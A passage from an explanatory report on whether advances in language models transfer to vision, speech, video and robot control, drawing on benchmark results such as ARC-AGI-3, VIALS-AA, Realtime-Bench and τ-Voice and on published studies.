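The results suggest that experts helped mostly by adding parameters, rather than by keeping text and images apart. The text-only model gained 1.6 from experts and the model trained on both gained 1.0, though the differences are small. If separation had been the main benefit, the model trained on both should have gained more.

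A simpler change is better evidence that separation helps. Tong's team gave text and image tokens separate feedforward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token on its own. This lowered perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 and slightly improved image generation. It added parameters to the model, but each token still used the same number, so computation per token did not increase. Brown's team similarly found that parameters reserved for images helped vision more than shared ones did.

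It is less clear whether a router will separate the modalities by itself. In Tong's model, most experts specialised in text, and more visual and mixed experts appeared in the later layers. Shukor and colleagues also found specialised experts, and their learned router did better than a fixed rule that sent images to one expert and text to another. But Khandelwal's models sent text and images to nearly the same experts. When images made up 10% of the training data, the model performed on images as if it had only 47% of its parameters, compared with 66% for text when text made up 10%.

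A vision encoder is another way of reserving parameters for images, and the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. Shukor's team fine-tuned models with about 1.5 billion parameters on visual questions. The model with an encoder averaged 46.8%, the model without one averaged 47.6%, and a model with experts but no encoder averaged 48.2%. Brown's team found a clear advantage for an encoder. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* reports that late fusion, which processes text and images separately before combining them, had lower visual loss but did not get better results on actual tasks.

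### How images can improve text

Training on images can also improve a model's performance on text-only tasks. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a small transformer and a simple puzzle. The puzzle gives a description such as "red circle, green triangle", then labels the circle as item A and the triangle as item B. The model has to identify which item is red.

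After training on text puzzles with up to eight shapes, the model solved puzzles of that size perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 37.2% on puzzles with more than eight. Buzeta's team then trained it on the same puzzle with pictures of the shapes instead of a description, and finally on a mixture of pictures and text. Its accuracy on text puzzles with more than eight shapes rose to 69.5%, even though it never saw that many in training.

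The text-trained model had learned to find an item by the position of "red" in the description, without connecting red to the circle. This shortcut worked for short lists but failed on longer ones. In a picture, a red circle can be anywhere, so the model had to link the colour to the shape. It kept doing so when it returned to text.

To check this, Buzeta and colleagues copied the model's internal activity from one puzzle into another. They chose pairs where relying on position would give a different answer from relying on content. In the last layer, the text-trained model relied almost entirely on position, while the image-trained model relied mainly on content.

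Pictures also take up many tokens, so image training had exposed the model to much longer sequences. To test the effect of length, the team added meaningless filler tokens to the text puzzles instead of using pictures. Accuracy rose by 20 points to 57.5%, compared with the 32 points that image training had added. Using both pictures and filler raised it to 83.6%, so the pictures helped beyond making sequences longer. But a text exercise designed to make position useless might have taught the model the same thing without pictures.

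Large models show a similar difference. On a text-only retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and the text model it was built from, Qwen3-8B, scored 62.6%. The vision-language model also relied more on content and less on position. However, its training included a lot of additional text and very long documents, which could improve retrieval even without images.

There is some evidence of wider gains. *See the Text* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a small Qwen model on instructions shown as images improved its scores on five text benchmarks more than fine-tuning it on ordinary text did. But Buzeta's team cites a study in which some multimodal models got worse at mathematical reasoning.

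A model can do better on text without being able to use images equally well. *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) found that vision-language models often beat the language models they were built from when both received text, but rarely did so when they had to rely on an image. On questions about a grid of animals, Mistral-7B scored 62.1% from a written version of the grid, while a vision-language model built from Mistral-7B scored 47.1% from the picture.

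### What a developer gives up

A model trained only on text will probably learn vision faster later, but the benefit may be small. Shukor and colleagues compared a model that started from a language model trained on more than two trillion text tokens with one trained from scratch. On captions, the model trained from scratch caught up after fewer than 100 billion tokens of multimodal training. On plain text and documents that mix text with pictures, it sometimes needed up to a trillion. Starting from a language model therefore helped much more with language than with describing images, at least in models with about a billion parameters.

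Leaving visual data out of pretraining also hurts performance. Tong's team gave the same visual fine-tuning to two models, one pretrained on text alone and the other on text and visual data. The second model did better with every type of image representation they tried. It had trained on twice as many tokens in total, so the result shows that adding visual data helps, but not that developers should cut text to make room for it.

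Khandelwal and colleagues estimate what such a cut might look like for a model with 120 billion parameters and a budget of 15 trillion training tokens. In their example, the developer has 15 trillion tokens of text, one trillion of images and half a trillion of audio, and cares equally about all three. The best plan under their law uses only 9.7 trillion tokens of text and makes 2.6 passes over the images and 5.3 over the audio.

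Their fitted values also give a rough estimate of the effect on text. Compared with spending the whole budget on text, the model would perform as if it had about 15% fewer parameters and had trained on 9 trillion text tokens instead of 15 trillion. The part of the text loss that depends on model size would be about 6% higher, and the part that depends on data about 19% higher. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which used models of up to 8.3 billion parameters and at most 150 billion tokens. The plan also depends on valuing the three modalities equally. A company that earns most of its money from programming would probably keep more of the text and accept weaker vision.

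## Can language and coding skill help vision indirectly?

A language model that programs well can make up for some weaknesses in its vision. It can write code that enlarges or measures part of an image, or turn a scene into symbols and reason about those. This helps most when a task needs precision and much less when the model has misidentified something. It is also often too slow when the scene keeps changing. Language models can also speed up research on better vision systems, but the time needed to collect data limits the gain.

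### Measuring an image with code

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 questions about scientific images and lets them run code and open image files. A model typically writes a short program to crop, enlarge or measure the image, looks at the result, and then answers or writes another program.

One question asks for the weight of the protein marked 22 in a picture of a gel. A gel separates proteins by weight, and a set of reference proteins, called a ladder, provides the scale. GPT-6 Astra opened the 412-by-409-pixel picture, made a copy four times as large, viewed the copy and correctly answered 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa). This took six turns.

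Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the same answer in 18 turns by measuring. It located the bands of the ladder and estimated the weights between them, in one version by assuming that the logarithm of the weight changes evenly with height. Its program printed these estimates, among others:

| Feature | Pixel row | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Printed number 22 | 159.0 | 53.0 kDa |
| Tip of the arrow | 168.5 | 49.7 kDa |
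| Centre of the faint spot | 172.0 | 48.7 kDa |

On this scale, 50 kDa is at about row 168, so the spot is only about four pixels inside the correct range. Measuring is useful when the margin is that small.

Grok 4.7 also measured, but got the question wrong. It used 27 turns, opened 20 images and drew grids and reference lines, then answered 50 to 70 kDa. Its final answer cites the printed number and the arrow, and Artificial Analysis thinks it estimated the weight from those instead of from the spot. Sonnet's figures fit this explanation, since the printed number would fall in the range Grok chose. More precise measurement wouldn't have helped, because Grok was measuring the wrong thing.

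Across the whole test, more inspection did not reliably mean better answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 63%. A question counts only if the model answers it correctly on all three attempts, which lowers some models' scores much more than others. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi scored only 45%.

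Artificial Analysis also looks at how models without native vision interpret the images. Such a model can't look at an enlargement, but a program can give it pixel values, positions and distances as numbers. In the gel question, the last part of Sonnet's method needs only row numbers and the known weights of the ladder. Writing a program to decide which faint smudge is the protein spot is much harder, and Grok got that step wrong.

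VIALS-AA gives every model the tools, so it can't show how much they add. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with and without tools on 39 questions from BabyVision, the test of basic visual skills. The questions were about mazes and tangled lines, where a closer look should help. When the model could enlarge any part of the picture and read the colours of single pixels, its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 63.2%, or by about nine questions. Tools also helped on HSS, the test of judgment about everyday scenes, but not with judging depth.

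### Did GPT-6 Astra see the games in ARC-AGI-3?

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games on a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People solve these games by looking at them, so the score would be evidence of strong visual intelligence if the model did too.

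GPT-6 Astra almost certainly received the ARC-AGI-3 games as text. ARC Prize documents each frame of a game as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 15, one for each colour. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that an action returns only a text representation of the frame and the current level. That article is about the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but for GPT-6 Astra OpenAI used its own version of the same harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The two settings that OpenAI describes changing don't concern images. ARC Prize also tests models that can't accept images.

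The result therefore shows exceptional reasoning about a scene given as exact symbols, but almost nothing about sight. Such reasoning is harder than it may sound, because a text grid doesn't directly show which cells touch. A vertical wall appears as one number in each of many rows, and the model has to work out that these numbers form a single object.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a person needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the model's credit for that level is roughly

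$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above full credit. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and an unfinished level earns nothing. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

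ARC Prize also published some of the notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing, in a compact notation it had invented for each game. One note, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the player's position, what it is carrying (nothing) and its direction. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two mechanisms in order. The model identifies the mechanisms by their colour numbers, 8 and 10, which is also consistent with it receiving the games as text.

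A note like this replaces thousands of cell values with the few facts that matter for the next move. When the model could carry forward only its own notes, its best score was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% in a harness that also preserved its private reasoning between moves and summarised long histories. Better memory probably explains the gain, since neither change gives the model a better view of the game.

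In a separate setup where GPT-6 Astra could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the guards patrolled. Another program compared predictions with what happened. ARC Prize counts results from this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Pictures or symbols?

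Experiments on the same games suggest that models do better with pictures than with symbols when they have little help, but that a better harness removes most of the difference.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms. Given only the grid as numbers, the model kept bumping into walls and ran out of actions after 200 to 300 attempts. Given a picture of the same grid, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. When it also had a breakdown of the scene and could write programs, it finished in six, compared with about ten for a person. Banwait ran each condition only once, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference between failing and finishing in 24 actions is large.

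Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on all 25 public games, and OpenAI's July article provides a comparable figure for text:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Text grids | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Official version | 13.3% | 47.3% |
| Continuous memory with summaries | 38.3% | 65.8% |
| Full VISTA harness | about the same as images | 99.0% |

The middle row is not a fair comparison because Han and colleagues also allowed more actions and more time, so the other two rows are more informative. In the official harness, replacing text with pictures more than tripled the score. In the full harness, where the model could look up any earlier frame, enlarge parts of it and keep notes, text did nearly as well as pictures.

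Part of pictures' initial advantage may therefore have come from memory. A text grid takes about 4,000 tokens, while the picture takes about 308. According to OpenAI, the official harness drops the oldest messages when the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could keep at most 42 text frames. Even with the full harness, text used more than twice as many tokens per game (71.9 million versus 30.7 million).

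Claude Opus 5 has reached near-perfect scores both from text, with the help of code, and from images. In Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, it worked only from text grids and wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. With VISTA, it scored a perfect 100 from images without writing programs to model the games. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen the public games in training, since they were available before its release. GPT-6 Astra's result is stronger in this respect because it comes from games that ARC Prize keeps private.

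These pictures are also very easy to see because they are made of flat coloured squares. When Han and colleagues drew the same games in three dimensions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 99.0% to 84.1%. The model used 20,640 actions, more than the 17,135 that people needed for the flat version.

Banwait and the ARC Prize Foundation disagree about whether perception limits models in these games. The Foundation argues that it doesn't, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one variant of a game without help and 97.1% with a specially built harness, even though the game's format was the same. It concludes that the model could read the frames and mainly lacked a good strategy.

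Banwait blames perception for most of the failures he examined. He wrote a program that turns a grid into a description of its objects and the relations between them. The description lists measurable properties, such as which areas connect, as facts, and gives each object's role as a guess with a quick test. He graded several such descriptions against an answer key he had prepared in advance. A plain listing of every cell scored 3 of 28 points, and the best version scored 25.

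The Foundation and Banwait may partly be using the word differently. The Foundation's evidence is about whether a model can read the contents of a frame, while Banwait includes working out which cells belong together and what the resulting object is for. His program also had trouble working out what objects are for. On 23 games he had not used to develop it, it got every cell and all the geometry right, but only 6% to 50% of its guesses about what objects do were correct.

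Turning a scene into symbols is reliable when code can measure the relevant features. In a grid, for example, a program can tell for certain whether two cells have the same colour. It can't be as certain about a photograph of a crowded table, because shadows change colours and objects hide parts of one another. The model has to recognise the objects before it can write a useful description of them, so its reasoning still depends on its vision.

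Better vision can also make such aids unnecessary. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with extra tools, while Claude Fable 5 finished it with a minimal, vision-only harness.

### When reasoning aids lower the score

Instructing a model to reason more carefully can reduce its accuracy on video. In *Perception First*, Alavi (2026) studied multiple-choice questions about short clips from creative video. No single frame shows the answer, so a viewer has to infer it from cues such as movement, camera position or how people behave. The best system had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer each question five times and used the most common answer. It scored 81.2% on the test set, close to the 83.0% scored by people without special training.

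Gemini was weakest at judging depth, viewpoint and counts, so Alavi wrote a procedure to help with depth. Its first steps were to check which object hides part of another, compare their sizes, and look at where they touch the ground. These are sensible cues, but applying the procedure to the 60 test questions about depth or point of view lowered the overall score to 75.4%.

That is a net loss of about ten questions out of 172, from a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the other aids that Alavi tried mostly pointed the same way:

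| Aid | Model | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the video first, then answer from the description | not stated | −9.3 |
| Describe the spatial layout first | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −6.1 |
| Split the question into smaller ones | Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.6 |
| Split the question into smaller ones | Qwen3-VL-32B | −2.1 |
| Take the most common of five answers | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −1.7 |
| Take the most common of five answers | Qwen3-VL-32B | +2.6 |

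The first row shows a basic problem with turning a scene into words. The model wrote its description before it knew the question, so it could easily leave out the small clue the question was about.

Splitting up the question helped the weaker model and hurt the stronger one. Alavi suggests that the stronger model already does this internally, so the extra steps mainly give it more chances to make an error and carry it forward. Voting helped the stronger model and hurt the weaker one, because it only helps if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong answer.

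Alavi concludes that perception, not reasoning, limits performance on this test. The best support is that in nearly all of the 47 errors he read in full, the model reasoned soundly from something it had misperceived, such as which of two people stood nearer. Gemini scored 60% on questions about depth and 95% on those about causes and motives, though each figure comes from only 20 questions.

The experiments support the conclusion less clearly, since improving the input barely helped Gemini either. A higher resolution raised its score by 2.8 points, which could easily be chance, and doubling the number of frames lowered it by about a point. Since neither sharper images nor better instructions helped much, the remedy probably has to come from training.

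### Tools and reasoning take time

Enlarging an image and thinking about it is practical when the image stays still. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on 30 web tasks and 20 games that continue while the model is thinking. A model may have to place a winning bid before an auction closes, or steer a moving snake towards apples. It can receive a new screenshot every second, along with a list of the items it can click. The list reduces the effect of inaccurate clicking on the results.

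GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable of the 12 models. It completed 36% of the tasks on all three attempts. The highest average success rate was 44%. To see how much of the difficulty came from time pressure, Tang and colleagues also ran six models with the environment paused during their reasoning. These are the results for two of them at high reasoning effort:

| Clock | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
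|---|---|---|
| Paused while the model thinks | 70% | 70% |
| Real time | 14% | 24% |
| 64 tokens per second | 30% | 34% |

The last row removes differences in the speed of the companies' servers. The environment moves forward by one second for every 64 tokens that a model writes, so an answer of $n$ tokens causes a delay of

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{64} \text{ seconds}.$$

A short action of 32 tokens takes half a second, and 640 tokens of reasoning take ten seconds. Both models did much worse with time counted this way than with the environment paused, so the problem is partly slow servers and partly that the models spend too long reasoning.

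In a board game with ten seconds for each move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the deadline but kept checking its coordinates. It took 12.5 seconds to make its first move and lost on time. When the clock was paused, more reasoning helped all six models. At 64 tokens per second, more reasoning lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%.

Speed alone isn't enough, since a model called Jev 1.13 responded in less than a second but completed only 8% of the tasks on all three attempts. Even with the clock paused, the best models failed nearly a third of the tasks. Tang and colleagues had another model classify 2,326 failed attempts, and it labeled 41% as specific to real time. About half of these came from thinking too long, and the rest came from missing a change on the screen or misjudging whether to act or wait.

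People had a success rate of 72.0% on the games, compared with 31.7% for the best model. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2% and people completed 7.3%, probably because people needed longer to read and understand unfamiliar instructions. Language ability can therefore save time when the hard part of a task is understanding text, but it doesn't make up for slow reactions to what happens on the screen.

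A system that has to act within a second needs to see correctly the first time, because code that corrects its first impression will often come too late. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns on the gel, which would be too slow for catching a falling cup.

### Language models that do vision research

None of these limits apply when a language model helps build a vision system that someone else uses later. The language model can take hours to do this work, and most of the programming and experiments are similar whether the new model handles text or images.

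In an early case from robot control, Ma, Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write reward functions, the code that scores a robot's performance during training (*Eureka*, 2023). GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's source code, but no images. It wrote several reward functions, software trained a simulated robot with each, and GPT-4 then used a summary of the results to write better ones.

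GPT-4's reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. This is good evidence that skill in language and programming can improve control of a body without any transfer inside one network. But people had already built the simulators, which supplied as much practice as the robots needed and measured exactly how well each attempt went. GPT-4 also designed only the reward functions, which are one part of the training process.

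Language models can also help prepare training data, as when Alibaba's team used an older model to rewrite image captions for Qwen3-VL. Programming skill may help too, because the code that draws a chart or a geometry diagram specifies exactly what is in it, and so can generate any number of examples with correct answers. This works less well for photographs of messy rooms, which code can't imitate as convincingly.

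The best figures on what research agents can do now come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

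These success rates don't directly measure how much faster the research becomes. For an optimistic estimate, suppose an agent tries every task first, its attempts and the checking take no time, and people do the remaining 54% themselves. The work then takes 54% as long, which makes it about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). Time spent checking would reduce this speedup. But researchers can also run many agents at once and try ideas they would never have had time for, so this calculation may miss some of the benefit.

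OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and presumably favour those that agents do well. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the share of all research that agents could complete. Evidence specific to vision would be even more useful, such as an agent designing and training a better general-purpose vision encoder than human researchers can with the same data and computation.

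### Why data collection can take most of the time

Even a very fast researcher has to wait for data. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to estimate the benefit of speeding up part of a program, shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose a vision project takes ten months, five for collecting and labelling images and five for programming and experiments. If AI does the second half ten times as fast, that half takes two weeks instead of five months. The project still takes 5.5 months, so it is only 1.8 times as fast:

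$$S = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} = \frac{1}{0.55} \approx 1.8.$$

If data collection takes only one month of the ten, the same improvement shortens the project to 1.9 months, and it becomes 5.3 times as fast. The table shows some other cases:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
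| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

In the first row, making programming a hundred times as fast instead of ten barely changes the result. Once programming takes two weeks, the five months of data collection make up 91% of the project, and a better programmer can do little to shorten them. The optimistic reading of OpenAI's figures gives an even smaller speedup. If the tasks in question make up half of a project and take 54% as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.3 times as fast.

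A language breakthrough can spread unevenly because some fields need more data from the physical world than others. Research on mathematics and programming needs little, because a computer can generate problems and check many of the answers. Vision research can use the billions of images that already exist, but someone may still have to label them or photograph what is missing. Robotics is shorter of data, because a real robot can collect it only as fast as the robot can move.

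Developers can shorten the slow part, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. A company can spend more money to reduce the wait, by hiring more people to label images or running more robots at once. Simulation can replace some of the data collection, as it did in *Eureka*. A research agent might also discover a training method that needs half as many images, which would shorten collection and help vision more than another tenfold increase in programming speed.

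## Do speech, video and robot control follow language?

Advances in language now carry over fairly well to speech, because a voice model can reason before it speaks or pass a hard question to a text model. They carry over much less to robot control. A language-based model helps a robot recognise objects and understand instructions, but a better model doesn't reliably improve the robot's movements. Models trained to predict video pick up spatial skills that text-trained models of similar size lack, though they are still far from being general problem solvers.

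### The same questions, spoken and written

In 2025 voice assistants reasoned far worse than the best text models. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA), adapted 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks. They dropped questions that needed a diagram or asked the listener to remember too much, rewrote the rest so that they could be read aloud, and had a speech synthesiser read them. LiveAnswer, in the last row below, is a system they built themselves. These are some of the results (accuracy in per cent):

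| System | Competition mathematics | Graduate science | Facts | Average of five subjects | Seconds to first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (text) | 74.8 | 42.2 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o (text) | 10.4 | 21.7 | 37.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-realtime (voice) | 6.1 | 13.0 | 27.4 | 11.3 | 2.7 |
| LiveAnswer (voice, with GPT-5) | 59.1 | 31.7 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 10.5 |

Most of the 69-point gap in mathematics between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime is not due to speech. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4o, an older text model that doesn't, scored only four points higher than GPT-realtime. GPT-realtime scored about nine points lower than GPT-4o in science and ten points lower on facts, though GPT-4o's access to web search may explain some of the difference on facts. Lin and colleagues deliberately chose the strongest text models as their baseline, and they acknowledge that their comparison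 can't isolate the effect of modality.

They suspected that the need to start talking quickly was to blame. A voice model can't take back what it has already said, whereas a text model can try several approaches and discard the bad ones. Their evidence is mixed. Letting Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model, think before speaking raised its response time from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, while its average accuracy went from 1.7% to 1.5%. But the model was so weak that extra time could do little to help.

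LiveAnswer transcribes the question, has GPT-5 solve it, and uses a faster model to turn GPT-5's work into speech. This closed 53 points of the 69-point gap in mathematics, or about 77%, but added a ten-second wait. Lin and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the narrating model, which sometimes contradicted GPT-5's solution. So GPT-5 could reason well about spoken questions once they were transcribed, and GPT-realtime lacked that reasoning ability.

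VERA can't tell us what share of the gap is due to time limits. Newer voice models come closer to an answer, because developers can set how much they reason before speaking. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) introduced a spoken version of Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists these scores for it:

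| Voice model | Minimal reasoning | High reasoning | Seconds before it speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 71.8% | 96.6% | 1.12 → 1.14 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 86.8% | 95.8% | 0.97 → 1.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 71.3% | 96.6% | 0.96 → 2.99 |

These models score 9 to 25 points lower when their reasoning is cut short, and this accounts for nearly nine-tenths of GPT-Realtime-2's mistakes. The extra delay from longer reasoning looks small, although *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports a delay of 2.33 seconds for the same model at high reasoning and notes that conversation benefits from delays under half a second. Competition mathematics would require much longer waits than these questions.

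### One model that listens and reads

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, gave two small open models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Phi-4-Multimodal, the same 1,000 questions as text and as synthesised speech. Testing the same model on both avoids mixing the effect of modality with differences in general ability, which always happens when a voice model is compared with a different text model.

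On three of the four kinds of question, the models did about as well with speech as with text. Averaged over those three, Qwen scored 1.9 points higher with speech, and Phi-4 scored 3.9 points lower. Nearly all the drop in accuracy was on "web of lies" puzzles. In one example, Alexis tells the truth, and Shenna, Yolanda, Ka and Inga each say that the person before them does too. The model has to work out whether Inga tells the truth. Qwen solved 86.8% of these puzzles with text but 52.8% with speech, and Phi-4 solved 91.6% with text but 50.8% with speech. Guessing would get about 50%.

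Hsu and colleagues found little sign that misheard names explain the models' difficulty with spoken puzzles. When they replaced every name in the written puzzles with a random string, Qwen's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. In one solution, Qwen called Ka "Cass" and Inga "Ignatia" throughout and still reached the right answer. They think the speech encoder, which compresses sound heavily, blurs the connection between each person and what that person claims. Accuracy on spoken puzzles rose to 69.2% for Qwen and 75.2% for Phi-4 when the models were told to list the people and write down each claim before reasoning.

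Part of this has a simpler explanation, which is that models sometimes skip step-by-step reasoning when a problem isn't given as text. When Phi-4 heard a puzzle, 97% of its answers were under 30 characters long, but when it read the same puzzle, it reasoned step by step. Qwen3-VL-8B also skipped the reasoning when it was shown images of printed problems, and asking it to work step by step removed most of the gap. For speech, careful instructions for all four kinds of question raised Qwen's overall accuracy by 8.5 points, but they raised its accuracy on text by 17.3, so the gap more than doubled, from 7.1 to 15.9 points.

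*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) also reports that all four speech models it covers did worse on spoken questions than on matched written ones. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) finds that this gap is larger on questions that need more reasoning. The second paper narrows the gap, using under 300 hours of audio, by giving the language model input close to text with added information about tone and rhythm. This resembles the light training that helped models reason about pictures of text.

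Speech also carries information that writing loses. On MMSU, a test where the answer often depends on how something sounds, Qwen scored 80.1% with the recordings and 49.0% with text. A language breakthrough would not help a model answer the questions that depend on sound if it received only a transcript.

### How voice models caught up

Handling a phone call is harder than answering a question. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models as customer-service agents on 278 tasks, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle and correcting the delivery address. The agent has to talk with a simulated customer and use the company's software. A program then checks whether the database is correct. The same tasks exist in a text version.

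GPT-5 completed 85% of the text tasks. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, completed 54%, and the best voice agent, from xAI, completed 51% with clear audio. Reasoning seems to matter more than speech here too. On telecoms tasks, xAI's agent beat GPT-4.1 by 58% to 34%.

The remaining difficulty has more to do with sound and conversation. With background noise, varied accents and interruptions, xAI's agent fell to 38%. Accents alone lowered its score on the retail tasks by 18 points, but lowered that of Google's agent by only one. Agents often failed at the start of a call because they got a name or email address wrong, even when the customer spelled it out, and so couldn't log the customer in. Ray and colleagues used synthetic voices for the accents, so the size of the accent effect is only indicative.

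These results are from March 2026, and voice agents have improved enormously since. The leaderboard from Artificial Analysis uses a revised version of the test, τ-Voice 2.0:

| Company | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio (Dec 2025): 22.8% | Gemini 4 Live: 75.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Realtime-1.5: 38.8% | GPT-Live-1 with Astra: 74.5% |

Phonic 1.1 had the best score in early December, at 82.8%. The test had changed, so comparing this score with GPT-5's 85% doesn't show that the gap has closed.

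OpenAI's newer system, GPT-Live, is a product version of LiveAnswer. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release*, reports that when it launched in July, the voice model handled the conversation and passed complex requests to GPT-5.5. The voice model keeps listening and talking while the other model works. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes how developers can pair the voice model with other models and tools.

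The voice model GPT-Live-1 is the clearest case in any modality of language ability carrying over immediately. It completed 59.3% of the τ-Voice 2.0 tasks when it relied on Sol at low reasoning and 74.5% when it relied on Astra at medium reasoning. Some of those 15 points come from the higher reasoning setting rather than the better model, but the whole improvement happened in text, because the voice model was the same both times. The two versions score almost the same on Big Bench Audio, at 89.0% and 90.1%.

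Delegation works for speech because a transcript usually keeps the information the other model needs, but no sentence could describe a tangle of lines or a slipping cup well enough for delegation to work.

### Why did predicting text work better than predicting video?

A model can learn from text by predicting the next word and from video by predicting the next frame. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that both kinds of data are plentiful, but language models have had far more impact outside entertainment than video models. This is odd, since video shows how objects fall, break and collide, while text only describes it.

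In June 2025, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine argued in his newsletter *Learning and Control* that prediction alone cannot explain the success of language models, because it should then have worked at least as well on video. His essay, *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, also explains why people might think prediction is simply the right learning method. If a simple algorithm reproduces much of what the human mind does, it is probably close to how the mind works.

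Levine's answer is that text contains the results of people's thinking, rather than raw data about the world. A model that predicts the next line of a proof or an argument has to imitate some of the thinking that produced it. Video records what happened in front of the camera, but not anyone's reasoning about what it means. In his version of Plato's cave, language models study shadows cast by human minds and recover much of the thinking behind them, without learning from the world as people do.

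If he is right, we can infer little about vision or movement from a language breakthrough. People have been writing down mathematics for thousands of years, but almost nobody writes down how they judge whether a book will fit into a gap or how tightly they hold an egg. His explanation would also differ from Moravec's paradox, because it depends on which skills people have recorded, not on how old those skills are.

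Three months later, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published evidence that video prediction had achieved more than this suggests. In *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners* (2025), they gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, then checked whether its video solved a task it hadn't been specifically trained for, such as outlining objects, finding edges or guiding a shape through a maze. Given ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes at least once, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

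Allowing ten attempts is generous. Veo also uses a language model to rewrite the user's instruction, which might have contributed to some solutions. But Wiedemer and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes when given only the picture, so the video model probably contributed much of the ability to solve them. The rapid improvement between versions is evidence against the idea that video prediction is a dead end. The image generators tested on BabyVision failed every maze, but those mazes were different and the models had to draw a solution in one image.

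### A video model against a language model

In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training more directly. They froze a video generation model, CogVideoX1.5-5B, and a language model of similar size, Qwen3-4B, then trained small sets of added weights for each on the same puzzles. Qwen received each puzzle as structured text. The video model was trained on short clips that showed the puzzle in the first half and the solution in the second, and at test time it had to generate the second half.

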